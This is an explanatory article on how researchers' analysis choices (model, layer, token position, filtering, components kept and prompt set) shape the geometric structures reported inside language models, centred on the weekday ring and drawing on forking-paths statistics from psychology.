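# Researcher degrees of freedom in neural network geometry analyses

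## What choices does an analyst make when looking for a shape inside a neural network?

Researcher degrees of freedom are the choices in an analysis that a researcher could reasonably have made differently and that can affect the result. The term comes from psychology, where such choices include when to stop collecting data and which participants to leave out. The same problem arises in studying language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. These models turn text into long lists of numbers. Each list can be treated as a point in space, and the points for related words sometimes form a recognisable shape. Researchers have reported shapes such as a ring of weekdays, a helix of numbers and a loop of colours.

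Such a shape could be useful. If a model places Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday on a ring, the ring may help explain how the model works out which day comes two days after Monday. The space has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so nobody can look at it directly. To find a ring, an analyst first has to decide where in the network to look, what text to feed the network, which few dimensions to keep and what would count as a ring.

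### Activations and the tools for reading them

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Most current models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers and compute a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token at each layer. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use because it takes little compute to study, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per activation. Mistral 7B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. Each layer adds its output to a running vector at the token's position, called the residual stream, and researchers looking for shapes usually take activations from there. A ten-token sentence therefore has about 120 activations in GPT-2 small and 320 in Mistral 7B, and an analyst who wants to know how the model represents "Monday" has to choose among them.

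Analysts usually use principal components to turn thousands of numbers into a picture. The first component is the direction along which a cloud of activations varies most. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Plotting any two components gives a two-dimensional view of the cloud. Many analysts first average the activations over all inputs that share one concept value, such as every sentence that mentions Monday. This average is called a centroid.

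A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that an analyst trains to read a concept from activations. It can pick up a concept that contributes little to the overall variation because the analyst supplies the right answers during training. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without such answers, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Many dictionary entries respond to one recognisable topic. When the activations for a concept seem to lie along a curve or surface, researchers call that shape a feature manifold, and its points stand for values of the concept.

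### The weekday ring, step by step

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) call the ring of weekdays the canonical example of such geometry. Much of that standing comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, in which Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) set out to challenge the idea that language models store every concept along a single direction. They wanted a method that could find counterexamples no one had specified in advance.

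They worked with GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. For GPT-2 they used sparse autoencoders that another researcher had already trained on every layer, and the published rings come from layer 7. For Mistral they trained their own on layers 8, 16 and 24, and their clustering results come from layer 8. They could have chosen other models, layers, dictionary sizes or sparsity settings.

Next, Engels and colleagues grouped similar dictionary entries into clusters. A sparse autoencoder that has to describe a ring with few vectors at a time tends to learn many entries that point to different places around it. Neighbouring entries will be similar, so a cluster of similar entries is a good place to look for a shape. For GPT-2, they sorted roughly 25,000 entries into 1,000 clusters with a standard algorithm, spectral clustering. Mistral's 65,536 entries were too many for that, so they linked each entry to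 its two nearest neighbours, cut every link with a similarity below 0.5 and got about 2,700 clusters. They did test alternative settings for this second method. Changing the number of neighbours hardly affected the result, but the cut-off mattered. The weekday entries are absorbed into one giant cluster if the cut-off is too low and break apart if it is too high, but the weekday cluster survives across a fairly wide range in between.

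They then rebuilt the activations from each cluster. For every token on which at least one entry of the cluster was active, they kept only the contribution of the cluster's entries, which removed whatever else the model represents at that token. The ring in the famous plots appears in these filtered activations, but an analyst could just as reasonably have used the raw ones. Engels and colleagues later projected raw Mistral activations from a set of weekday arithmetic problems into the plane they had found, and the weekdays formed a circle there too, so the filter did not create this particular ring.

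In the fourth step, they projected the rebuilt activations onto principal components, coloured each point by its token, and inspected the plots by eye for about 500 of the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters and about 2,000 of the 2,700 Mistral clusters. They found five circles, for days, months and years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 and for days and months in Mistral. They say the plots in the paper use the components "that most clearly show circular structure". In GPT-2, those were the second and third for days and months, and the third and fourth for years. They skipped the first component because it tracks how strongly the cluster fires and shows up as the radius of the circle, so that the whole cloud resembles a cone. They also plot the other components in an appendix, but the choice of which pair to display for each concept still depended on the data.

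Last, they scored the clusters with two numbers meant to tell a truly two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional features that happen to share a plane. The separability index asks whether the two coordinates are independent of each other. For a cloud of points f, it is

S(f) = min I(a; b),

where a and b are the coordinates of the points after a rotation, I is their mutual information (how many bits knowing one coordinate gives about the other), and the minimum runs over all rotations. Latitude and longitude are the authors' example of a pair that can be independent, and such a pair scores near zero. A ring scores high, since a point's horizontal position leaves only two possible heights however one turns the axes.

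The second number, the mixture index, picks up features that take turns, such as separate directions for separate breeds of dog. It is

M(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] ),

where v and c define a line across the plane and the maximum runs over all such lines. Engels and colleagues set ε to 0.1, so M is the largest share of points that any line can have within a tenth of the typical distance from it. A high value means that much of the cloud huddles along one line. The best candidates therefore combine a high S with a low M. In the plane of its second and third components, the GPT-2 weekday cluster has an S of 0.95 bits and an M of 0.475.

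Scoring the clusters also involved choices. To estimate S, the researchers divided the plane into a 40 by 40 grid and tried 1,000 angles. They averaged each index over four planes (components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 5), but could have used only the best plane or only the first. They ranked the clusters by S multiplied by 1 − M, which put days 9th, months 28th and years 15th out of 1,000. A footnote gives a second ranking rule, based on each cluster's worse position in two sorted lists. Under that rule, days came 8th and years 12th, but months fell to 105th.

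The scores add less to the plots than a reader might assume. Engels and colleagues picked out the circles by hand before applying the indices, and they present the circles' high ranks mainly as a sign that the indices work. Neither index tests for a circle or for the order of the days. An open arc or a horseshoe can also keep its two coordinates dependent under every rotation. A good score therefore supports the claim that the feature needs two dimensions, but the claim that it is a ring with the days in order rests on the plots.

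The same paper uses a second method to find the ring, which involves its own choices. On 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", the authors kept the first five principal components at the weekday token and trained a linear probe to map each day to its place on a perfect circle. Editing the activations through this probe changed the models' answers. Here the analyst specifies the circle beforehand and fits the probe to it, so the number of components matters. Seven centroids span at most six dimensions. With six components and an added constant, a linear probe could put almost any seven centroids exactly on a circle, in any order. The authors used five components and no constant, and give overfitting as the reason for reducing the dimensions.

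### Degrees of freedom and forking paths

None of these decisions is a mistake, and Engels and colleagues disclose nearly all of them, so an outsider can retrace the analysis. Psychologists learned from experience that the effects of defensible decisions accumulate. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) introduced the phrase "researcher degrees of freedom" for the many decisions that researchers make while collecting and analysing data, such as whether to gather more, which observations to exclude, which conditions to compare and which measures to combine. Researchers rarely settle all of these beforehand, and more often try several options and report the one that worked.

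Simmons and colleagues simulated experiments in which no effect existed and counted how often at least one analysis came out significant at the usual 5% level. Choosing between two outcome measures or their average raised the rate to 9.5%. The rate was 7.7% with the option to add participants after a first test, 11.7% with flexible control for gender, and 12.6% with the option to drop one of three conditions. Combining all four raised it to 61%. They also ran a real experiment on 20 students and used this kind of freedom to get statistically significant evidence that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles made people nearly a year and a half younger. They attribute such results to ambiguity about the right choice combined with a wish for a result, not to dishonesty.

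Researcher degrees of freedom are a concern even for someone who ran a single analysis, as Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths*. Call the data y, the full set of analysis choices φ and the resulting test T. If a researcher fixes φ before seeing y, the test means what it appears to mean. If a researcher computes T for many values of φ and reports the best, that is fishing. Gelman and Loken think a third procedure is far more common, in which the researcher computes one test, T(y; φ(y)), with choices that the data suggested. Different data would have suggested different but equally reasonable choices. The forking paths are these other analyses, which nobody ran.

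Analyses that a researcher never ran can still affect the p-value of the one they did. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were nothing to find, and that probability depends on everything the researcher would have accepted as a result. Suppose a cloud of weekday activations has no ring in it, and a test for rings wrongly passes 5% of shapeless clouds. An analyst plots four pairs of components, picks out by eye one that looks somewhat like a ring, and tests only that pair. If the four views are independent and the analyst reliably spots any view that would pass, the chance of a false ring is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, even though the analyst can truthfully report running one test.

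Someone who fished, running the test on all four pairs and reporting the best, would have the same 19%, but would also have a list of four tests and could correct for them. The other analyst has only one test to list. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, argues that even a complete list of the analyses conducted is not enough, because a valid p-value requires knowing what the researcher would have done with other data. Rubin (2017), in *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*, gives the example of a researcher who transforms a variable because it is skewed in this sample. In another sample the variable might not be skewed and the researcher would leave it alone, so the untransformed analysis is a second path.

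Having the hypothesis in advance does not help much either, because, as Gelman and Loken point out, one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones. A ring in the first two components at layer 5 would confirm that "the model represents weekdays on a ring", and so would a ring in the second and third at layer 7. The components that Engels and colleagues chose to plot are an example of φ(y), since they would presumably have plotted the third and fourth components if those had shown the clearest circle for weekdays. They report no p-value for their search for circles, so there is no error rate to correct, but readers cannot tell how often such a wide search would produce an equally good picture when no circle exists. Estimating this would also require accounting for choices in data preparation, which for a neural network means the autoencoder, the clustering and the filtering.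 Gelman (2018) stresses the role of data preparation in the title *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis*.

Multiplicity may be less of a problem for neural networks than for psychology. Gelman and Loken say it would be no great problem with large real differences, large samples and little measurement error. A network has almost no measurement error, because the same input gives the same activation every time, and an analyst can run as many sentences as the budget allows. This protects against some false findings, but the analyst still has choices to make, and some samples are still very small because there are only seven weekdays, however many sentences mention them.

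A defensible change of method can alter the shape that researchers report. Engels and colleagues describe GPT-2's representation of the years of the twentieth century as a circle. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) took the same feature from the same layer, but rescaled every activation to unit length and looked at three components instead of two. They describe an open curve that bends through space like a distorted timeline. The disagreement can be worse in other kinds of network analysis. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran 15,840 defensible versions of a search for circuits (the connections in a network that produce a given behaviour). Among the 7,561 versions that yielded an answer, 73% of pairs gave different answers.

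### Exploring and claiming

Analysts still have good reason to look at plots. Nobody could have predicted that a particular cluster in GPT-2's layer 7 would hold the months of the year. Someone had to go through hundreds of clusters, and choosing the clearest view is a sensible way to do that. Gelman and Loken call it "completely reasonable" for good scientists to refine their hypotheses in light of the data, and Gelman (2024), in *Forking paths and workflow in statistical practice and communication*, treats forking paths as part of open-ended data analysis in general, apart from any damage to p-values. Analysts can explore in any way they like, but what they find is only a candidate result.

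Because analysts have so many choices, a claim that a shape exists needs evidence that could have counted against it. The weekday ring has some evidence of this kind. In Mistral, tokens for "weekend" landed between Saturday and Sunday, and tokens for "winter" between December and January, though a search for circles didn't require either result. Later teams made quite different choices and also recovered the days in calendar order. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) found this order near the end of Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, and Gupta and colleagues found it near the beginning. The finding that weekdays lie in a circle in several models is about as secure as any in this field. It doesn't establish that the stretches between the days carry any meaning in the model, which Gupta and colleagues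 dispute.

Analysts make two further choices in almost every study. The first is which model to examine. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, observes that the field has not agreed on what a representative sample of language models would be. Trott tracked one simple component, an attention head that attends to the previous token, across small models that differed only in size and random starting point. The head emerged at similar points in training, but its position varied considerably, so its location in one model is weak evidence of its location in another. The second choice is how to draw a path through the data points. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) compares a smooth curve through the labelled weekday centroids with a path that an algorithm learned without labels, and the two take different routes through the same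 activations.

The table compares the main choices in three studies of the weekday ring. The column for Engels and colleagues describes their original search through clusters.

| Choice | Engels and colleagues | Wurgaft and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues | Other common options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small, Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, with Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL as checks | Other sizes; the same model from other random starting points |
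| Inputs | Any text that activates the cluster | Arithmetic questions about days | 20 sentence templates, each with all seven days | Excerpts from web pages |
| Layer | 7 (GPT-2), 8 (Mistral) | 28 | 2 | All layers; the layer with the clearest shape |
| Token position | Wherever the cluster is active | Where the answer is due | The weekday itself | The end of the sentence |
| Filtering | Keep one autoencoder cluster | None | None | Rescale to unit length; keep a probe's directions |
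| Averaging | None, one point per token | Centroids by correct answer | Centroids by the day named | Centroids by sentence type |
| Dimensions kept | The two components with the clearest circle | First 64 components | All | First two or three components |
| Shape | Circle, judged by eye | Cubic spline through the centroids | Closed cubic spline through the centroids | Open curve; helix; path learned without labels |
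| Check on the geometry | Separability and mixture indices | Match between distances along the curve and distances between the model's outputs | Whether the shortest tour of the centroids follows the calendar | Error of a circular probe |

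## How much do the layer, the token position and the chosen inputs change the shape?

Wurgaft et al. and Gupta et al. both found a ring of weekdays in calendar order in Llama 3.1 8B, but the two rings represent different things. With prompts such as "What day is two days after Monday?", an analyst could correctly report a ring of weekdays from either an early layer at the weekday token (here "Monday") or a late layer at the end of the prompt. The early ring represents the day named in the question, and the late ring represents the day the model is about to answer (here Wednesday).

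### From the word to the answer

In the residual stream, layer i adds an update cᵢ to the running vector xᵢ:

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + cᵢ.

At the bottom of the network, the vector for "Monday" contains little besides the identity of the word. Higher layers add information from earlier tokens but never from later ones, so only the last token's vector can include information from the whole prompt. At the top, the model turns that vector into probabilities for the next token. Activations therefore shift across the layers from mostly representing the text so far to mostly representing the coming word.

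Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, measured where the change happens. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B 144 problems such as "Four months from January is" and steered the models by altering their activations as they ran. In one version, they moved the activation at the month's own token from the January centroid towards that of another month. In the other, they moved the last token's activation from the centroid of one predicted answer towards that of another. Steering the month's token had an effect mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers, and steering the last token mainly in the final third. They saw the same switch with weekdays and clock times. Always reading activations at two-thirds of a model's depth leaves an analyst with one less choice, but that depth is close to the switch.

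Gupta and colleagues found a similar handover in Llama using Wurgaft and colleagues' 49 weekday problems. At layer 2, the activation at the weekday token identifies the named day every time, while the activation at the end of the prompt identifies the answer only 12% of the time, slightly worse than guessing among seven days. The figure for the answer first exceeds 80% at layer 18.

Wurgaft and colleagues write that they chose a late layer so that the model would have finished computing the geometry, which is sensible if the aim is to study answers. They grouped the prompts by correct answer. Each answer has seven prompts, in which each starting day and each interval from one to seven appears once, so the effects of starting day and interval largely cancel out in the averages. The resulting ring shows how Llama arranges the days it might output next, and it is less direct evidence for the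 ring at the word "Monday" than the shared name suggests.

Depth can also change how many dimensions a concept seems to need. Bürger and colleagues (2024) analysed layer 12 alone and reported that separating true statements from false ones in activation space takes two dimensions: a general direction that works for all statements, and one that flips when a statement contains "not". Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the measurement at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, the direction that flips explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated.

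Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture captures a transitional stage. An analyst at layer 7 would have reported something closer to a single direction, but the wrong one, because probes they trained on plain statements at layers 4 to 10 classified those statements almost perfectly and mislabeled almost all the negated versions. No single layer suited all their tasks. The truth of simple facts became readable in early layers, and the truth of arithmetic in much later ones.

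The amount of context a concept requires seems to matter in general. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports that bracket depth and table columns, which a model can work out from the token itself, form clean one-dimensional curves from the embedding layer onwards. Table rows and indentation depend on other positions and form shapes of two to four dimensions, which attention builds up. Someone who analyzed only the embedding layer would probably find the curve for columns but miss the shape for rows.

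### Neighbouring layers

An analyst who finds a ring at layer 7 will often find it at layers 6 and 8 as well. The results at those neighbouring layers add little evidence, because each layer adds an update to the previous layer's vector rather than replacing it. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports cosine similarities above 95% between neighbouring layers late in a network, where 100% would mean that the vectors point the same way. If an update is perpendicular to the vector it is added to, a similarity of 95% means that the update is about a third as long as that vector. The overlap between layers is greater in larger models, according to *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024).

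Layers further apart also overlap. *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) fitted a linear formula with a constant term to predict a later layer's activations from an earlier layer's. In Pythia 1.4B and Gemma 2 9B, the formula explained a large share of the variance across gaps of several layers, though less as the gap grew. A linear formula turns a ring into another ring or an ellipse unless it flattens the plane containing the ring, so a shape can reappear in many layers even if the model doesn't use it. Trying all 32 layers of a model and keeping the best still raises the chance of a false positive, though by less than 32 unrelated attempts would.

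Although all layers write to the same stream, a shape in it may not persist from one layer to the next. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the updates of different layers over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Mistral, neighbouring updates point in partly opposite directions (average cosine similarity about −0.2, with a low of −0.4), so each layer partly undoes the previous layer's update. Updates from layers further apart show no such opposition on average. The reversals are most frequent at punctuation and at numbers and dates, where researchers look for helices and rings. GPT-2, the source of several published rings, doesn't show these reversals.

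Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers produce candidate features and that the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. A shape found at one layer could be a candidate that the next layer removes. Finding it again at the next layer makes that less likely, but doesn't help rule out a quirk of the prompts as the cause, since both layers processed the same prompts.

Comparisons across layers are more informative when the analyst uses the same probe at each layer without refitting it. Engels and colleagues did this in Mistral with a circular probe trained on weekday problems at layer 8. At that layer, edits made with the probe put the target answer ahead of the original by 2.58 logits (the raw scores from which a model computes probabilities). At layer 6, edits with the same probe left the two answers about level. A second probe, fitted inside the plane that their sparse autoencoder had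 found at layer 8, gave a slightly smaller lead of 2.01 at layer 8 but still worked at layer 6, with a lead of 2.32. Both probes had fitted a circle at layer 8, but only the second had picked out directions that also mattered at layer 6.

### The concept's own token, the last token or an average

Gupta and colleagues found that in ordinary web text, the weekday ring is sharpest at the weekday token. At later positions, they could hardly read the day, and the ring in the same plane shrank to about a tenth of its size. The claim that the model represents weekdays on a ring is therefore true only at the weekday token in such text. Arithmetic prompts are different because they require the model to work out an answer at the last token.

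Many researchers average over all tokens to get one vector for a text. If a ring appears at only one of ten tokens, averaging shrinks it to a tenth of its size and adds the contributions of the other nine. The ring shrinks more in longer texts, so the average can mix the concept with the length of the text.

Averages might still suit a property that is spread across a text. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* by separating rhetorical questions from genuine ones in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With their simplest probe, the difference between the two class means, the average and the last token both scored 0.60 to 0.65 in early layers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In deeper layers the last token reached about 0.8. The average generally did worse, and on one of the two datasets its scores varied sharply from layer to layer.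 They suggest that averaging makes context available before attention has carried it to the last token, but dilutes the signal in later layers. They used the last token for the rest of the study, a reasonable choice based on these results.

### Retesting the weekday ring

Two earlier observations suggested that the points between the days on the ring are meaningful. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" and "very late on Tuesday" and plotted the activations at layer 30. The early version lay towards Monday and the late version towards Wednesday. Wurgaft and colleagues steered Llama's last-token activation at layer 28 along a smooth curve through the centroids of the seven days. The probability moved from each day to the next in order, whereas steering along a straight line made it jump between non-neighbouring days. If both observations are about the ring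 itself, the ring is a continuous scale of time. Gupta and colleagues tested this interpretation at a different layer and token, with different prompts.

From their 20 templates for plain sentences, such as "On Monday, she missed her train", they computed the seven centroids at layer 2 and drew the closed curve σ(u) through them. To steer a sentence that names day s, they replaced the activation a at the weekday token with

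a + σ(u) − cₛ,

where cₛ is the centroid of day s and u runs once around the curve. When u reaches another day, the formula swaps that day in. Between days, it moves the activation to a place that exists only because someone drew a curve there. Gupta and colleagues took equal steps and measured how far the model's output moved at each one. The output hardly changed near a day and changed rapidly between days, like a staircase with seven steps. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response.

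The main experiment avoided arithmetic because having to answer with one of seven weekdays could produce steps by itself. After an arithmetic question, the seven weekday names get 74% of the model's next-token probability, compared with 2% at the end of the plain sentences. But the staircase appeared with both kinds of prompt, so the arithmetic does not explain it.

The steering location does make a difference. On the arithmetic prompts, steering the weekday token at layer 2 gave a stepwise change, and steering the end of the prompt at layer 28 gave a smooth one. This comparison changes both the layer and the token. Their effects are hard to separate on this task because the answer is not yet present at the end of the prompt at layer 2, and steering the weekday token no longer produces the right answer by layer 22.

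Gupta and colleagues attribute the contrast to each layer's distance from the output. Few layers remain after layer 28, so a change there affects the output probabilities almost directly, and a vector halfway between Monday and Tuesday gives a mixture of the two. A change after layer 2 passes through the rest of the network, which can suppress some differences and amplify others. Wurgaft and colleagues' smooth transitions are therefore real but weak evidence that the model itself uses the points in between.

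Gupta and colleagues also measured how strongly a tiny change at layer 2 affects layer 28, at points across the disc around the ring. Earlier work had found that networks often react less to small changes near naturally occurring activations. Here, the effect was weak at the seven days, and the regions of weak effect extend inwards and outwards from them like spokes, which gave the paper its title.

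The size of the contrast depends on the direction of the change. Along the ring, Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive between the days as at them, Mistral 6.7 times and GPT-2 XL 1.3 times. Over all directions together, the ratios were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01. This evidence for seven separate states is strong for movement along the ring in Llama and Mistral, and slight otherwise. Gupta and colleagues caution that low sensitivity may not reliably indicate natural activations, and that their result could depend on how they drew the curve.

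#### Clock times

Gupta and colleagues next tested whether times of day fill the gaps between the days, by combining 22 clock times with seven days in sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." If position on the ring tracked time through the week, the hours of one day would spread over most of the gap to the next. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, but the clock times shifted a day by at most 6.3 degrees. Early hours were closer to the previous day, as expected, so the pattern that Engels and colleagues saw is reproducible. However, phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

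The model does encode the hour, but nearly all the variation between hours (99.8%) lies outside the plane of the ring. To find out which direction the model uses, Gupta and colleagues took prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and steered the weekday token. Moving it halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it the same distance along the difference between "late" and "early" activations, with the part along the ring removed, shifted the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. This is better evidence than the small angles because they tested both directions in the same sentences, and only the second had more than a negligible effect on the hour.

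#### Uncertainty between days

A point between two days might also represent uncertainty about which day is meant. Gupta and colleagues built 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five degrees of preference between the two days. They took activations from layer 28 at the full stop, because the model has not yet processed the second day when it processes the first. As the wording became more balanced, the activations moved 21% to 27% closer to the centre of the ring along one day's spoke and barely moved sideways. When the wording favoured the other day, most activations lined up with that day's spoke instead.

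Averaging all the activations together would have hidden this. For a sentence evenly balanced between Monday and Thursday, some activations sit near Monday's spoke and others near Thursday's, so their centroid falls in the gap, where there are few activations. An analyst who plotted only centroids would have seen uncertainty move smoothly around the ring. Gupta and colleagues separated the two groups before averaging. They could not separate them cleanly for neighbouring days, whose spokes are too close together, so the test is weakest for the pairs that matter most to the idea of a continuous ring.

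#### Natural text

For the largest test, Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used about a third to find the plane of the ring and plotted the other 32,799 at layer 28. At first sight, the plot contradicts the idea of seven separate states, because the points for neighbouring days overlap. The points for a single day scatter by 0.65 of the ring's radius, and neighbouring days are only 0.90 of the radius apart.

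They then replaced the last word of every excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The scatter fell to 0.23, and seven distinct clusters appeared. The preceding text had mostly shifted all seven days in the same direction. If it had rotated the ring, moving each day towards the next, the subtraction would not have removed that movement, because shifts around a circle cancel in the average. An analyst could defend either plot, since the raw plot shows where activations fall and the centred plot shows whether context moves one day towards the next.

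The seven days kept their calendar order in the retest. In every ring that Gupta and colleagues fitted, the shortest round trip through the seven centroids followed the calendar, and in the clock-time steering experiment this held at each layer from 2 to 28. The claim that points between two days have their own meaning failed the retest, at least for the meanings anyone has tried. Hours, doubt and ordinary context did not move any day far around the ring. However, weekdays are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave open whether a continuous concept such as colour would behave the same way.

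### A direction in three languages

A direction is a simpler object than a ring, so it is easier to vary several choices and count what changes. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade et al., 2026) studies the direction that separates pleased messages from annoyed ones in English, Hausa and Yoruba. The models are AfroLlama and three versions of Google's Gemma 4, and each language has 100 pairs of messages on 25 topics. The direction is the difference between the pleased and annoyed activations, averaged over pairs and scaled to unit length.

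To see whether other messages would give the same direction, they split the topics randomly into two halves, computed a direction from each half and took the cosine similarity, averaged over 100 splits. They picked the layer with the highest agreement on ten topics and reported its agreement on the other fifteen. They considered only layers where the direction had an overlap below 0.15 with a direction that separates long messages from short ones.

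Without the length rule, the search in AfroLlama for Yoruba, with averaged tokens, would have selected layer 2, where the agreement between the two halves was 0.943. The overlap with length there was 0.997, so the result reported as sentiment would have been almost entirely sentence length.

At the final token, agreement was 0.74 to 0.87 for English, 0.59 to 0.76 for Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba. Said and colleagues then redrew the division between the ten selection topics and the fifteen test topics, for twenty divisions in total. English ranked first, Hausa second and Yoruba third in all 77 comparisons where every language had an eligible layer. With averaged tokens, this order held in 56 of 65 comparisons. The 77 comparisons show that the ranking doesn't depend on a lucky split, but they aren't independent, because the divisions reshuffle the same 25 topics.

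The choice of layer was much less stable. Said and colleagues tried four limits for the overlap with length, and the selected layer was the same at all four in 16 of the 24 combinations of model, language and token method. In the other eight, listed below, the selected layer changed or an eligible layer appeared only at a looser limit.

| Model | Language | Token method | Limit 0.10 | Limit 0.15 | Limit 0.20 | Limit 0.25 |
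|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | Yoruba | Average | 23 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Yoruba | Final token | 26 | 26 | 24 | 24 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Hausa | Final token | 29 | 29 | 29 | 23 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Hausa | Average | 16 | 16 | 16 | 45 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Yoruba | Average | 37 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| AfroLlama | Hausa | Average | 0 | 0 | 31 | 29 |
| AfroLlama | Yoruba | Final token | None | 27 | 14 | 14 |
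| AfroLlama | Yoruba | Average | None | None | 32 | 32 |

None of the eight is English, the language with the most reproducible directions at the final token. Changing the topics had a similar effect. For Gemma 4 12B at the final token, four different layers came out best across the twenty divisions in English, and thirteen did in Yoruba. When the underlying direction is weak, small changes in the data or the rule determine which layer looks best, so "the Yoruba sentiment direction is at layer 29" would be a much less reliable claim than "Yoruba directions agree less than English ones".

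An analyst can show that a concept is readable from a layer without having found a stable direction for it, let alone a stable shape. In the weakest case, Yoruba in Gemma 4 E2B, the two halves agreed at only 0.10, yet a probe at the same layer classified 62.5% of messages correctly, against 50% for guessing.

### Which inputs a claim covers

Before computing anything, analysts decide which prompts to keep. Each filter has a practical reason, but it also narrows the set of texts the claim applies to.

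#### One template

Engels and colleagues used a single sentence pattern for their weekday problems, and Wurgaft and colleagues used one for each task. With one pattern, the words around the weekday hardly vary, so the context shifts every activation in nearly the same direction and the ring looks tidier than in natural text. A claim based on such prompts covers only that sentence pattern. Gupta and colleagues' 20 templates extend the weekday result to short statements about a person's day, and their web excerpts extend it to English web text that ends in a weekday.

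Added instructions and the source of the texts can also affect the results. Poulis and colleagues found that asking the model to judge whether a statement is correct changed the direction of their truth probes and how well the probes worked on other tasks. Yao and colleagues trained probes for rhetorical questions on Twitter posts and on Reddit comments, and each worked reasonably well on the other site, with scores of about 0.7 to 0.8. But when both probes ranked the same texts, the overlap between the questions they ranked as most rhetorical was often below 0.2, where 1 would mean identical sets. Some probes responded to a rhetorical stance that ran through a longer argument, and others to the syntax of a single question. A claim about "the rhetorical direction" therefore applies to the kind of text used to train the probe.

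Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix. They linked the helix to arithmetic, most strongly to addition and subtraction. Showing that these models also place the numbers in prices or street addresses on a helix would require prompts that contain prices and addresses.

#### Single-token words

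All seven weekday names are single tokens in the three models that Gupta and colleagues studied, so the obvious place to read each name is at its token. But Llama 3.1 receives 2026 as two tokens, 202 and 6, and neither holds the whole value. An analyst who keeps only single-token numbers in Llama can make claims only about whole numbers up to 999. In other languages, keeping only single-token words would remove much of the vocabulary. Said and colleagues count about 1.1 tokens per word in their English messages and 2.6 to 2.9 in Yoruba, so a shape that an analyst finds by studying only single-token words may describe little besides short, common words.

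#### Correct answers

Engels and colleagues kept all 49 weekday problems, although Mistral solved only 31 of them and Llama 3 8B only 29. Many analysts would drop the failures, since a model that gets a problem wrong may not be doing the computation under study, but this limits the claim to problems the model can solve. The filter would not have helped with GPT-2, which solved 8 of the 49, about as many as by guessing. GPT-2 has a clear ring of weekdays but can't use it for this task.

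Keeping the failures is risky too, because it can create a ring if the analyst groups prompts by the correct answer. Suppose the last token's activation depends only on the day the model is about to output, and the seven possible activations are all equally far apart, so they have no circular order. Suppose also that the model solves 31 of 49 problems and its errors are split evenly between the day before and the day after the correct one. The centroid for Wednesday then includes some prompts where the model was about to output Tuesday or Thursday, which pulls neighbouring centroids together. The first two principal components would show the seven centroids on a perfect circle in calendar order and explain about 65% of the variance. Without the errors, no pair of components would explain more than a third.

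In this example, the ring comes entirely from grouping the mistakes with the right answers. This grouping could not explain a ring at the weekday token, where analysts group by the day in the prompt, but it could contribute to any ring of answers. Haim and McNamee avoid the problem by grouping prompts by the model's own prediction. Dropping the wrong answers would also avoid it, but would upset the balance of Wurgaft and colleagues' full set of 49 prompts. If a model solves mostly the problems with short intervals, the remaining prompts with the answer Wednesday will mostly name Monday or Tuesday, so the ring of answers will partly reflect the days named in the prompts.

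#### Answers within range and prompts that respond

Wurgaft and colleagues dropped problems whose answers fell outside a chosen range, such as letters after Z and ages below 10 or above 100. The age filter removed 81 of 990 problems, so the curve describes ages from 10 to 100. Other researchers, including a team that reported a sphere of stars, choose prompts on which the model performs well, so their claims apply to wordings that favour good performance.

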